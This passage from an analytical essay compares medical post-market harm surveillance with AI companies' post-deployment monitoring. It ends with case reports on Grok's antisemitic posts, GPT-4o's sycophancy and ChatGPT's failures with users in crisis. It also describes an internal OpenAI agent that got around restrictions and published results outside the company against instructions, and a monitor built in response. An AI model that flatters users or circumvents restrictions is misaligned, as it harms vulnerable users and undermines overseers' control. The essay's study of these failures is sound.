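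Classen and colleagues chose these hospitals for their well-established safety programmes. Yet a third of admissions involved at least one harm, and a manager who relied on staff reports would have known of only four of the harms. The researchers counted any unintended physical injury caused by care if it led to death or required extra monitoring, treatment or time in hospital, so the total includes injuries that nobody could have prevented. Staff have less reason to report an unforeseeable drug reaction than a mistake, so the four reports do not measure how often staff hide mistakes.

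Staff often see the injury but do not think of it as something to report. A nurse, for example, may regard confusion after a sedative as part of being old and ill. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined harms to patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, who left hospital in October 2008. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* found that the hospitals' reporting systems had captured only 14% of these harms. According to administrators, staff did not regard 61% of the harms as reportable, and the other 25% were of kinds that staff usually reported but had not reported this time.

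The inspectors did the same for patients who left hospital in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that many hospitals still defined harm narrowly. TechTarget calls it an improvement that hospitals missed 49% of harms in the later report, compared with 86% in the earlier one. Some of that improvement may come from a wider count, because the earlier figure covered only incident reports and the later one covered any surveillance system the hospital had.

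Hospitals usually did not investigate the harms they captured. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had captured 94 harms in the later sample, mostly through record review or real-time monitoring of patients. The inspectors had enough information about 48 of these, of which hospitals had investigated 17. If the 48 were typical, hospitals investigated fewer than one in five of all harms, including those they had not captured. They were also no more likely to capture severe harms than temporary ones.

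### Whether total harm has fallen

Researchers can also use record review to test whether years of improvement work have made hospitals safer overall. *Temporal trends in rates of patient harm resulting from medical care* (Landrigan, Parry and colleagues, 2010) applied the trigger tool to ten hospitals in North Carolina, a state that had worked hard on safety. The study sampled 100 admissions from every quarter between 2002 and 2007, and reviewers read the records in random order so that a reviewer who grew stricter over time would not create a false trend. Reviewers inside the hospitals found about 25 harms per 100 admissions, with no significant change over the six years. This rules out a dramatic improvement, but harm could still have fallen by a useful amount. The best estimate was a fall of 1% a year, and the data were also compatible with a fall of 6% a year, or about a quarter over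 five years.

National figures are similarly uncertain. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* estimates that 27% of Medicare patients in hospital suffered harm in October 2008 and 25% in October 2018. The later estimate came from 770 patients. By the sample size formula used earlier for anxiety, detecting that difference reliably would require about 7,500 patients in each year.

Bates, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care*, found harm in 23.6% of 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. A Harvard study of the 1980s found harm in 3.7%, but Fierce Healthcare points out that it used narrower criteria. A single year's figure cannot show a trend, and results vary widely even among studies with similar methods. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*, a review of such studies, reports rates from 7% to 69% of admissions. Hospitals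 differ in their patients, but also in their reviewers and the quality of the notes those reviewers read.

Healthcare Dive describes the most encouraging evidence, a much larger study of 244,542 patients at 3,156 American hospitals. Between 2010 and 2019, harms fell from 195 to 119 per 1,000 discharges among patients with pneumonia, and from 204 to 130 among those who had major surgery. The study counted 21 specified harms, such as falls, pressure sores and certain infections, whereas the trigger tool counts anything that injured the patient.

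Hospitals tend to try to reduce the harms that someone counts. Medicare also cuts payments over certain harms, but only 5% of the harms the inspectors found in 2018 were on its main penalty list, so listed harms could fall sharply while total harm fell much less. The best reading of these studies is that hospitals have reduced many of the harms they track, but that nobody has reliably measured how far total harm has fallen. An AI company that reported falling rates for a fixed list of bad outputs would leave its users similarly unsure how far bad outputs had fallen overall.

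### Harms found after a drug's approval

Drug regulators also rely heavily on voluntary reports. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not been reported. In 19 studies of a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was still 85%.

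Missing reports are a particular problem when a regulator needs to know how often a harm occurs. Sixty reports could mean 1,000 cases if people report 6% of them, or 200 if a newspaper story has raised the share reported to 30%.

Regulators still find many harms after approval. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2001 and 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had a safety event, defined as a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) or an official safety communication. Only three of these events were withdrawals. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, long enough for a company that replaces its chatbot every two months to release 25 versions.

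The trials before approval were unlikely to find most of these harms. According to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017), most of the main trials enrolled fewer than 1,000 patients and followed them for six months or less. By the rule of three, if an injury doesn't occur in a trial of 1,000 people, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 333. A six-month trial also cannot detect harms that first appear later.

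Studies of newer drugs give higher figures, partly because they count more kinds of warning. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, examined 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, on preliminary evidence of benefit, between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 (69%), and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. Most of these actions added ordinary label warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Six drugs gained a boxed warning and two left the market for safety reasons. Similarly, in *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, 69% of the rare-disease drugs studied had some later safety change to their labels, but only 14.5% had a serious one.

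These percentages do not measure how dangerous the drugs were, because a regulator issues a warning only after someone finds harm. In the cancer study, the FDA acted on 12 of the 13 drugs whose makers had to include safety analyses in their follow-up studies, compared with 24 of the other 39. The analyses may have uncovered more harm, or the FDA may have required them for drugs it already had doubts about.

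A drug can stay on sale for years after a harm is first reported. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* gives two median times for withdrawn drugs launched after 1960: four years from launch to the first report of a reaction, and ten years from launch to the first withdrawal. Both intervals are shorter for more recent drugs.

### Four drugs whose harms came to light differently

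How soon people recognise a harm depends heavily on how unusual it looks. Thalidomide caused almost unmistakable injuries. The German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in October 1957, and pregnant women in dozens of countries took it for sleeplessness and nausea. If a woman took it during a few critical weeks of early pregnancy, her baby could be born with severely shortened or missing limbs. The usual estimate is that it affected about 10,000 babies worldwide.

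A children's clinic in Hamburg saw one baby with these limb malformations in 1959, 30 in 1960 and 154 in 1961. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician, questioned the families. Some mothers had thought the sedative thalidomide too harmless to mention until he asked about it directly. He warned its manufacturer, Grünenthal, in mid-November 1961, and the company withdrew the drug in West Germany later that month. In Australia, the obstetrician William McBride independently noticed malformations among babies whose mothers had taken the drug, and he published a letter about them in December.

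Neither doctor needed a large study, but the harm still took four years to recognise, because even a highly distinctive injury goes unnoticed until somebody sees several cases together. West Germany had no national register of malformations, so a doctor who delivered one affected baby could not know that colleagues elsewhere were seeing the same thing.

Diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, took much longer. American doctors prescribed it from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage, and kept doing so after a 1953 trial in Chicago found that it did not work. In the late 1960s, doctors in Boston saw several young women with clear-cell cancer of the vagina, which was almost unknown at that age. One patient's mother mentioned that she had taken DES during the pregnancy.

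Arthur Herbst and two colleagues then compared eight patients with 32 women of similar age born in the same hospitals. They reported in 1971 that seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the other 32 mothers had. If the drug were unrelated to the cancer, all seven mothers who took it would be in the patients' group by chance only about once in 2.3 million times. Later that year, the FDA warned doctors against using DES in pregnancy. By then, millions of American women had taken it or been exposed to it before birth.

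Only about one exposed daughter in 1,000 developed the cancer, but its discovery led researchers to follow the others, and they found more common problems. Robert Hoover and colleagues estimated in 2011 that 33% of exposed daughters had experienced infertility by age 45, compared with 15.5% of unexposed women. Infertility has many causes, so a woman who could not conceive in 1975 had little reason to suspect pills her mother had taken in 1950.

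Rofecoxib caused heart attacks, which doctors already saw every day. Merck sold the drug as Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller meant to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. *Failing the Public Health* (Topol, 2004) reports that it reached the American market in May 1999 and that more than 80 million people had taken it by the time Merck withdrew it in September 2004. Many users were old enough to be at risk of a heart attack anyway, so a doctor who saw a single case had little reason to suspect a painkiller.

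In 2000, a trial of 8,076 patients found more heart attacks among those taking rofecoxib than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. This was possible, but the trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether it was true. Researchers later pooled Merck's placebo-controlled trials. According to Medical Xpress (2009), the data available by June 2001 already showed a 35% higher risk of death or a cardiovascular event caused by a clot with rofecoxib. The figure rose to 39% by April 2002 and 43% by September 2004.

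Merck finally withdrew rofecoxib because of a placebo-controlled trial testing whether it prevented growths in the bowel. In that trial, 46 patients on rofecoxib had a confirmed heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on placebo. Given the time patients spent in the trial, about 24 of the 46 would have been expected to have such an event without the drug, and nobody could tell which. The researchers first reported that the extra risk began only after 18 months of treatment. According to BTW Media, they later withdrew this claim because the proper statistical test did not support it, so rofecoxib should not count as an example of a harm with a known delay. In 2005, the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

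Comparing women who took menopausal hormone therapy with women who did not gave a misleading picture of its effect on the heart. Doctors had prescribed oestrogen for menopausal symptoms since the 1940s. In 1975, two studies found the risk of cancer of the lining of the womb to be several times higher among users, a difference large enough to show clearly in studies of a few hundred patients. Doctors then added a second hormone, a progestin, to protect the womb. By the 1990s, many also believed that hormones protected the heart, because women who took them had fewer heart attacks than women who did not.

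The Women's Health Initiative tested this by randomly assigning 16,608 American women to combined hormones or a placebo. Its safety board stopped this part of the study in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years. For every 10,000 women who took the hormones for a year, there were seven more cases of heart disease, eight more strokes and eight more breast cancers than on placebo, but five fewer hip fractures and six fewer bowel cancers. The earlier studies were probably misleading because women who chose hormones tended to be richer and healthier. About six million American women were taking the combination, which would mean nearly 5,000 extra breast cancers a year if the trial's average applied to all of them. Later analyses found that the balance of benefits and harms was more favourable for women who started in their fifties than the overall average suggested.

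| Drug and harm | Rate without the drug | Rate with the drug | Evidence that established it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide: severe malformations | About 1.5% of babies, counting all malformations | Almost 20% among McBride's patients | Two doctors' observations |
| DES: clear-cell cancer in young women | Close to zero | About 1 daughter in 1,000 | 8 patients and 32 controls |
| Rofecoxib: heart attacks, strokes and similar events | 0.78 per 100 patients a year | 1.50 per 100 patients a year | Placebo-controlled trials with thousands of patients |
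| Combined hormones: breast cancer | 30 per 10,000 women a year | 38 per 10,000 women a year | A trial of 16,608 women |

A daughter's risk of the DES cancer was much smaller than a patient's risk from several years of rofecoxib. Yet doctors needed only eight patients to identify the cancer's cause, because the cancer was almost unknown in young women who had not been exposed to DES. Detection depends mostly on how common the harm is compared with its normal rate. An AI agent deleting a company's database would be easy to notice even if it happened once in a million tasks, whereas a tool could make half its users slightly worse at checking their own work without anyone noticing.

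### Searching insurance records on a schedule

Active surveillance looks for less distinctive harms without waiting for a doctor to suspect them or a trial to reveal them by chance. In 2007, partly because of rofecoxib, the US Congress told the FDA to build a system that could search the records of at least 100 million people. The system, Sentinel, began as a pilot and became fully operational in 2016.

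Insurers and hospital groups keep their own records for Sentinel in a common format, listing the medicines each person collected and the diagnoses, procedures and hospital stays that followed. When the FDA has a question, it sends every partner the same computer program. Each partner runs it on its own records and returns mainly totals, so the FDA can combine the results without collecting everyone's medical history in one place.

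Analysts can repeat such a search every month as more people start a drug, comparing the number of injuries with the number expected among similar people on an older drug. But each look at the data is another chance of a false alarm. If analysts accept a 5% chance at each look, the overall chance rises to about 14% after five looks and 25% after twenty. Sequential methods therefore require stronger evidence from the start, to keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole period at 5%. For example, 18 heart attacks when ten were expected would be convincing in a single planned test, but usually not in monthly testing over several years.

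Brown, Kulldorff and colleagues (2007), in *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks*, tried this on old records from nine American health plans. They used five drug-injury pairs that doctors already knew were linked and two with no known link. The method flagged four of the five linked pairs, between 13 and 39 months after surveillance began, and neither of the other two. This is a good result for ordinary insurance records, but the researchers already knew which injury to look for with each drug.

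Sentinel's pilot detected a rare harm that a large trial had not shown. The trial, of nearly 70,000 babies, tested a vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea in infants, and found no increase in intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel. Katherine Yih and colleagues searched insurers' records covering more than 500,000 first doses and checked the cases against medical charts. They reported in 2014 that the vaccine caused about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 babies given a first dose. They knew to look for intussusception because an earlier rotavirus vaccine had left the market in 1999 after causing it. The condition was also easier to detect because it appeared within days and nearly always brought the baby to hospital.

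A search of patients' records can mislead, as it did with the blood thinner dabigatran. After the drug's American launch in 2010, the FDA received a surge of reports of serious bleeding. Doctors may have reported bleeding more readily with dabigatran than with warfarin, the older drug, because warfarin was already well known to cause it. The FDA checked the records in Sentinel's pilot and found that bleeding in the stomach and bowel was less than half as common with dabigatran as with warfarin, but this quick comparison did not adjust for differences between the patients. FDA researchers later compared more than 134,000 older patients, matched on age, illness and many other factors. They found 28% more serious bleeding in the stomach and bowel with dabigatran than with warfarin, but about two thirds less bleeding in the brain.

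Researchers call the distortion from such differences confounding. They can adjust for recorded differences but not for unrecorded ones, such as how lonely someone was before trying a chatbot.

### Registries for hip implants

Joint registries also routinely search for harm, but each follows a single kind of operation. For every hip replacement, the surgeon records the patient, the hospital and the exact components. If any surgeon in the country later replaces the implant, the registry links the second operation to the first. Analysts can then compare how many implants of each model have failed after one, five or ten years.

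Registry data exposed a serious fault in some artificial hips with a metal ball in a metal socket. Manufacturers had hoped these would last longer than hips with plastic sockets, but in some patients, wear released metal particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. In 2007, the Australian registry identified an unusually high rate of repeat operations for one model, the ASR, which DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, had introduced about four years earlier. DePuy stopped selling it in Australia in December 2009 and recalled it worldwide in August 2010. By then, surgeons had implanted about 93,000.

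In 2012, Alison Smith and colleagues used the registry for England and Wales to examine whether the problem went beyond one model. Of the more than 400,000 hip replacements with a conventional stem, about 31,000 were metal-on-metal. They estimated that 6.1% of younger women with a large metal-on-metal hip would need another operation within five years, compared with 1.6% of those with a common metal-and-plastic hip.

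Every model of hip implant sometimes fails, so a second operation does not by itself show that a model is defective. The registries succeeded because they recorded second operations for nearly everyone, along with the implant each person had, so that each implant could be compared with others on the market. But they do not count patients who live with a painful hip, or are too frail for more surgery, as failures. Even with good data, three years passed between the Australian finding and the worldwide recall.

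### How soon records could have exposed rofecoxib

*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) examines when a routine search of British patients' records from 1999 to 2004 could have detected the danger. One of its two methods compared rofecoxib users who had a heart attack or similar event with other users of the same age and sex at the same medical practice, to see whether those with an event were more likely to be taking the drug at the time. The other compared each patient's use of rofecoxib just before the event with the same patient's use in earlier months.

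The comparison between patients first gave a warning after three years of sales, and the comparison within patients did so after two. Moslemzadeh and colleagues conclude that Britain could have detected the harm within two years of the drug's arrival, about three years before Merck withdrew it.

That estimate is plausible but probably optimistic. Over the full period, the extra risk was 18% by the first method and 83% by the second, although both used the same records. Comparing patients with their earlier selves can exaggerate the risk of a drug that is becoming more popular, because people are then more likely to be taking it later, regardless of its effects. The estimate at the two-year warning was almost four times the normal risk, far above what the trials found. The researchers also knew which drug and injury to examine, whereas a regulator in 2001 would have had to pick out this warning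 from searches covering many drugs and possible injuries.

An earlier warning might not have changed much, either. By 2001 the naproxen trial was public, and the placebo-controlled trials would have shown a raised risk if anyone had combined them. The FDA added information about heart risks to the label in April 2002, but Merck kept selling the drug for more than two years. A signal from British records would not have forced anyone to act, though it would have made Merck's explanation about naproxen harder to defend, because the comparison was between people taking rofecoxib and people who had stopped.

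### Outcomes that nobody codes

All these searches depend on someone having recorded the outcome. Insurers' records show heart attacks, broken bones and operations well, because hospitals charge for them. They contain little about poor concentration or strained marriages, and someone who never sees a doctor about insomnia will not appear in a search for it. The discharge codes in Classen's three hospitals missed most injuries even among patients who were already in hospital.

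Harms that take years to appear are also hard to detect. Americans often change insurers when they change jobs, and the new insurer may have no record of medicines they took years before. A search of current American insurance records could easily miss another drug like DES, because the drug would be in the mother's file and the cancer would appear twenty years later in her daughter's. Countries that give every resident a permanent health number can link these records more easily, but someone still has to think of looking across generations.

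Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, want governments to build similar links for AI, connecting information about which products contain a model, how people use those products, and what incidents or wider effects follow. They recognise that users expect their conversations to be private, that companies regard usage figures as commercially sensitive, and that use is harder to track when anyone can run a model on their own computer. They suggest asking users to donate their data, or analysing usage data in ways that protect users' identities.

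Sentinel's method of leaving records where they are and returning mainly totals would help with privacy. But in Sentinel, the same insurer usually pays for both a person's medicines and hospital care, so it can connect the two without asking anyone else. AI companies mostly lack this advantage. Before a search for harm among chatbot users could begin, someone would have to match the company's logs with the records of doctors, schools and employers, person by person and with permission.

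## Case reports from AI companies' own deployments

Without such records, AI companies have to learn from their own logs, users' reactions and the judgement of their staff. OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have published accounts of faults they discovered only after release. These accounts are similar to the case reports doctors write about one or a few patients. McBride's letter on thalidomide shows how a case report can alert people to a harm nobody was looking for. But case reports cannot show how common a harm is or how many cases went unnoticed.

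### A fault that anyone could see

xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers people publicly on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated some code and accidentally gave Grok a set of discarded instructions. Grok began posting antisemitic messages and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

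xAI's staff noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July. According to a company statement quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), they ran experiments to find out which instructions were responsible, and blamed three lines. One said that Grok was not afraid to offend, another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI then removed the old code and published Grok's new instructions.

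A deploy-observe-adjust loop is best suited to faults like this one, because the posts were public, a single post showed that something was wrong, and the cause was only hours old. Even so, Grok stayed online until about 3 p.m., hours after staff had noticed the problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and GPT-4o was the default model. To update such a model, OpenAI's engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them. Several reward signals score the model's answers during training.

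OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the April update. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

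To see how this can happen, suppose in an invented example that the main signal scores a flattering answer 3 points below a frank one. Adding users' ratings raises the flattering answer's score by 2 points, and a second change also raises it by 2. Either change alone leaves the flattering answer 1 point behind, but both together put it 1 point ahead, so training favours flattery.

OpenAI tested the combined model in four ways, none of which specifically measured sycophancy. It used sets of standard questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. It ran safety tests that dealt mainly with malicious users but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff talked to the model at length. Finally, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares how groups of users respond to different versions.

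The A/B test counted in the model's favour. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), four employees say that users in the test preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. The test probably measured this correctly, but users' approval was the wrong measure. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well even in a fair comparison between groups.

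OpenAI writes that a few expert testers who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the good A/B results outweighed these concerns. OpenAI later called the release a mistake.

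The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained immediately. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The fault was clear to OpenAI by Sunday the 27th, and late that night its staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. They began restoring the previous version on Monday, and the process took about 24 hours.

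Users hated a model that other users had just preferred. OpenAI explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Compliments become irritating when repeated, but a thumbs-up records only the reaction to a single answer. Users who post examples online can also recognise a pattern together, which is harder for people in a small test who don't know who else is in it.

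The loop worked well, judged by the April update alone. OpenAI began the rollback four days after the rollout started, compared with a three-year delay in recalling the ASR hip.

But the sycophancy had begun before the update and continued after the rollback. In March, Altman and other leaders had received a rush of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The version OpenAI restored in April dated from late March, and Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to restore an older version because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI kept GPT-4o as the default until August, when it switched to GPT-5, which was less validating.

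The deployment process therefore caught a sudden jump in sycophancy but missed how sycophantic the model had already become. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, which was true compared with the one it had just withdrawn. Testing every version against a fixed standard for sycophancy could have shown that the March model also had a problem. A researcher had already described the risk in 2021, and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

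After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over staff's qualitative concerns, even when the measurements looked good. This is sensible, because delaying a change to a chatbot's personality usually does users little harm. However, one correct hunch does not show how often such hunches are right, and the promise will be hardest to keep when an update is popular. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

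Adding a test for sycophancy does not by itself fix it. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was a problem across the industry, and that fully fixing it would require larger changes to how companies develop and train models.

### Users in mental distress

Sycophancy is particularly dangerous for people who talk to a chatbot about their delusions or despair. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI had no routine way of finding these people. Its investigators searched for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

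Staff had raised the danger years earlier. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI's technology powered some of the companions on Replika, an app for creating AI friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some of the harm to users, she told the Times, "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The company still did not count the cases, even though Krueger had asked about the danger, which makes this different from the harms Wentworth worries about, the ones nobody thinks to ask about.

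OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and first studied users' emotional attachment to it about two years later, in the autumn of 2024. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated how many users showed signs of a crisis. It published the results that October, almost three years after ChatGPT's launch. The table gives the estimates from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people assume 800 million weekly users, and the groups overlap.

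| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Fall in unsatisfactory answers in actual use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall in unsatisfactory answers rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 80% | 42% |

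OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change these estimates considerably because the signs are rare. Suppose 0.05% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 80% of them but also flags 0.03% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.07% of users, and more than 40% of those flags would be false alarms.

Without a comparison group, even perfect figures would not show how many people ChatGPT had harmed, because in any group of 800 million people, some will be in crisis in a given week. The estimates are still useful because they show that even a very small added risk among users in crisis could affect thousands of people.

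The reported improvements are in ChatGPT's answers and don't show whether fewer users came to harm. OpenAI wrote guides to good and bad answers, then used them both to train the model and to measure its progress, so the model may have learned to satisfy the guides better than it learned to help people. The clinicians, who provide a partly independent check, also preferred the new model's answers, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Their smaller percentages are not directly comparable with the others because they rated the new model against GPT-4o.

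GPT-5 was supposed to be safer than its predecessors, but it soon needed correction. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress when it launched the model. On a deliberately difficult set of mental health conversations, the earlier GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 27% of the time, compared with 92% for the version deployed on 3 October.

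The company was also slow to use its research on emotional reliance in routine testing. In May 2025, it acknowledged that this research was not yet part of its process for approving releases. Almost six months later, it said it was adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

### Lawsuits and later changes

Much of the public evidence about individual users came from journalists and families. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. In one of the best-known cases, Adam Raine, a California teenager, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025 and died in April. The chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family.

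After Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, had also gone wrong in long conversations two and a half years earlier. The faults were different, but both showed that developers need to test chatbots in conversations as long as the ones people have. That lesson apparently did not carry over well enough to the later product.

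By 1 December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated cases in California, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Florida had sued the company in June, and eight more states did in October. As Bernard and Hendrix explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to make them dependent.

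These are allegations. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asked people to reserve judgment because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

Lawsuits are a poor guide to how common a harm is, because people are most likely to sue over the worst cases. But the evidence about exposure can be unusually good. A doctor investigating DES had to find out whether a patient's mother had taken the drug decades earlier, whereas a chatbot's exact words may survive in the user's account. Charbel Habib is suing over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. He told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. He believes these conversations convinced Mathias that a person of his character was bound to suffer. We can't tell from the chat record what Mathias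 would have done without the chatbot.

OpenAI has continued to change the product. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in early 2026 it described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. In August 2026 it launched a separate version for teenagers, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. It automatically assigns users to this version if they say they are 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18.

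Outside tests suggest real but incomplete progress. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a child safety group, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, but it could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A year later, the group tested ChatGPT for Teens and called it an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of failures in the alerts meant for parents. Missed alerts are particularly bad because parents who have switched on monitoring may take silence as reassurance.

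Human reviewers cannot easily fill the gap. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI promised to publish a Community Safety Report. The first is due in early 2027, more than four years after ChatGPT's launch, and will cover the second half of 2026. Sina's *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the report will address violence prevention, other community safety problems and how well the company's safeguards work.

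According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. That number measures how often the company acted. To judge its safeguards, readers would also need to know how many of the people it referred were dangerous and how many dangerous people it missed. Hospitals' incident reports had the same weakness.

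### A small internal release

OpenAI released another model much more cautiously, limiting it to internal use and monitoring what it did. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the model had behaved in ways that existing tests had not revealed.

Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them. The new model often kept trying and sometimes found a way around the restriction. Once, it published results outside the company after being told to share them only internally.

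The existing safeguards mostly checked one action at a time, so each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. In the other two OpenAI cases, the checks also covered too little of what happened over time. Users rated single answers from GPT-4o, although its flattery became most obvious over many answers, and ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress grew weaker as conversations grew longer.

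OpenAI paused access and used the incidents to design new tests. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the new model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until the user has examined it.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed low severity. It restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

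This case comes closest to the small-scale testing that improvement science recommends. OpenAI found the fault while few people were using the model, changed both the model and its safeguards, and checked them with a replay before letting staff use the model again. But the replay covered situations that OpenAI already knew about, so it was a weak test of how the safeguards would handle new ones. The lack of reported serious incidents in the following weeks is better evidence, although OpenAI did not publish how many tasks staff ran in that time. If they had completed 300 long tasks without a serious incident, the 95% upper confidence limit on the incident rate, by the rule of three, would still be about 1 in 100 tasks.

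The small release did not make every mistake reversible, either. OpenAI quickly withdrew the model's published results, but other people had already seen the new method and used it in a public competition. One entry came from an Anthropic model, which found the method and credited its source. The information was harmless, but if it had been dangerous, the withdrawal would have come too late.

This approach also suited the fault, because the unwanted actions appeared in logs within hours or days and OpenAI could see that they broke an instruction. A few expert users would be much less likely to reveal a rare harm, or a slight loss of skill that developed over years. The episode also does not establish that OpenAI's other agents are safe. The states that sued in October 2026 cited the company's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, and Iowa made a separate claim about how OpenAI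 tests autonomous agents.

### What company reports leave out

The cases differ most in how easily someone could see the harm.

| Case | Who was exposed | What existing measures showed | Who noticed first | Time to correction | What remained unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, July 2025 | People using or reading Grok on X | xAI had not expected the code change to alter Grok's instructions | xAI's staff reported noticing the next morning | 16 hours until shutdown | Any lasting effect on readers |
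| GPT-4o, April 2025 | About 500 million weekly users | Standard tests and the A/B test were favourable | Some expert testers before release, then users | 4 days until the rollback began, about 3.5 months until a less validating default model | The March version's sycophancy, which OpenAI did not measure before restoring it |
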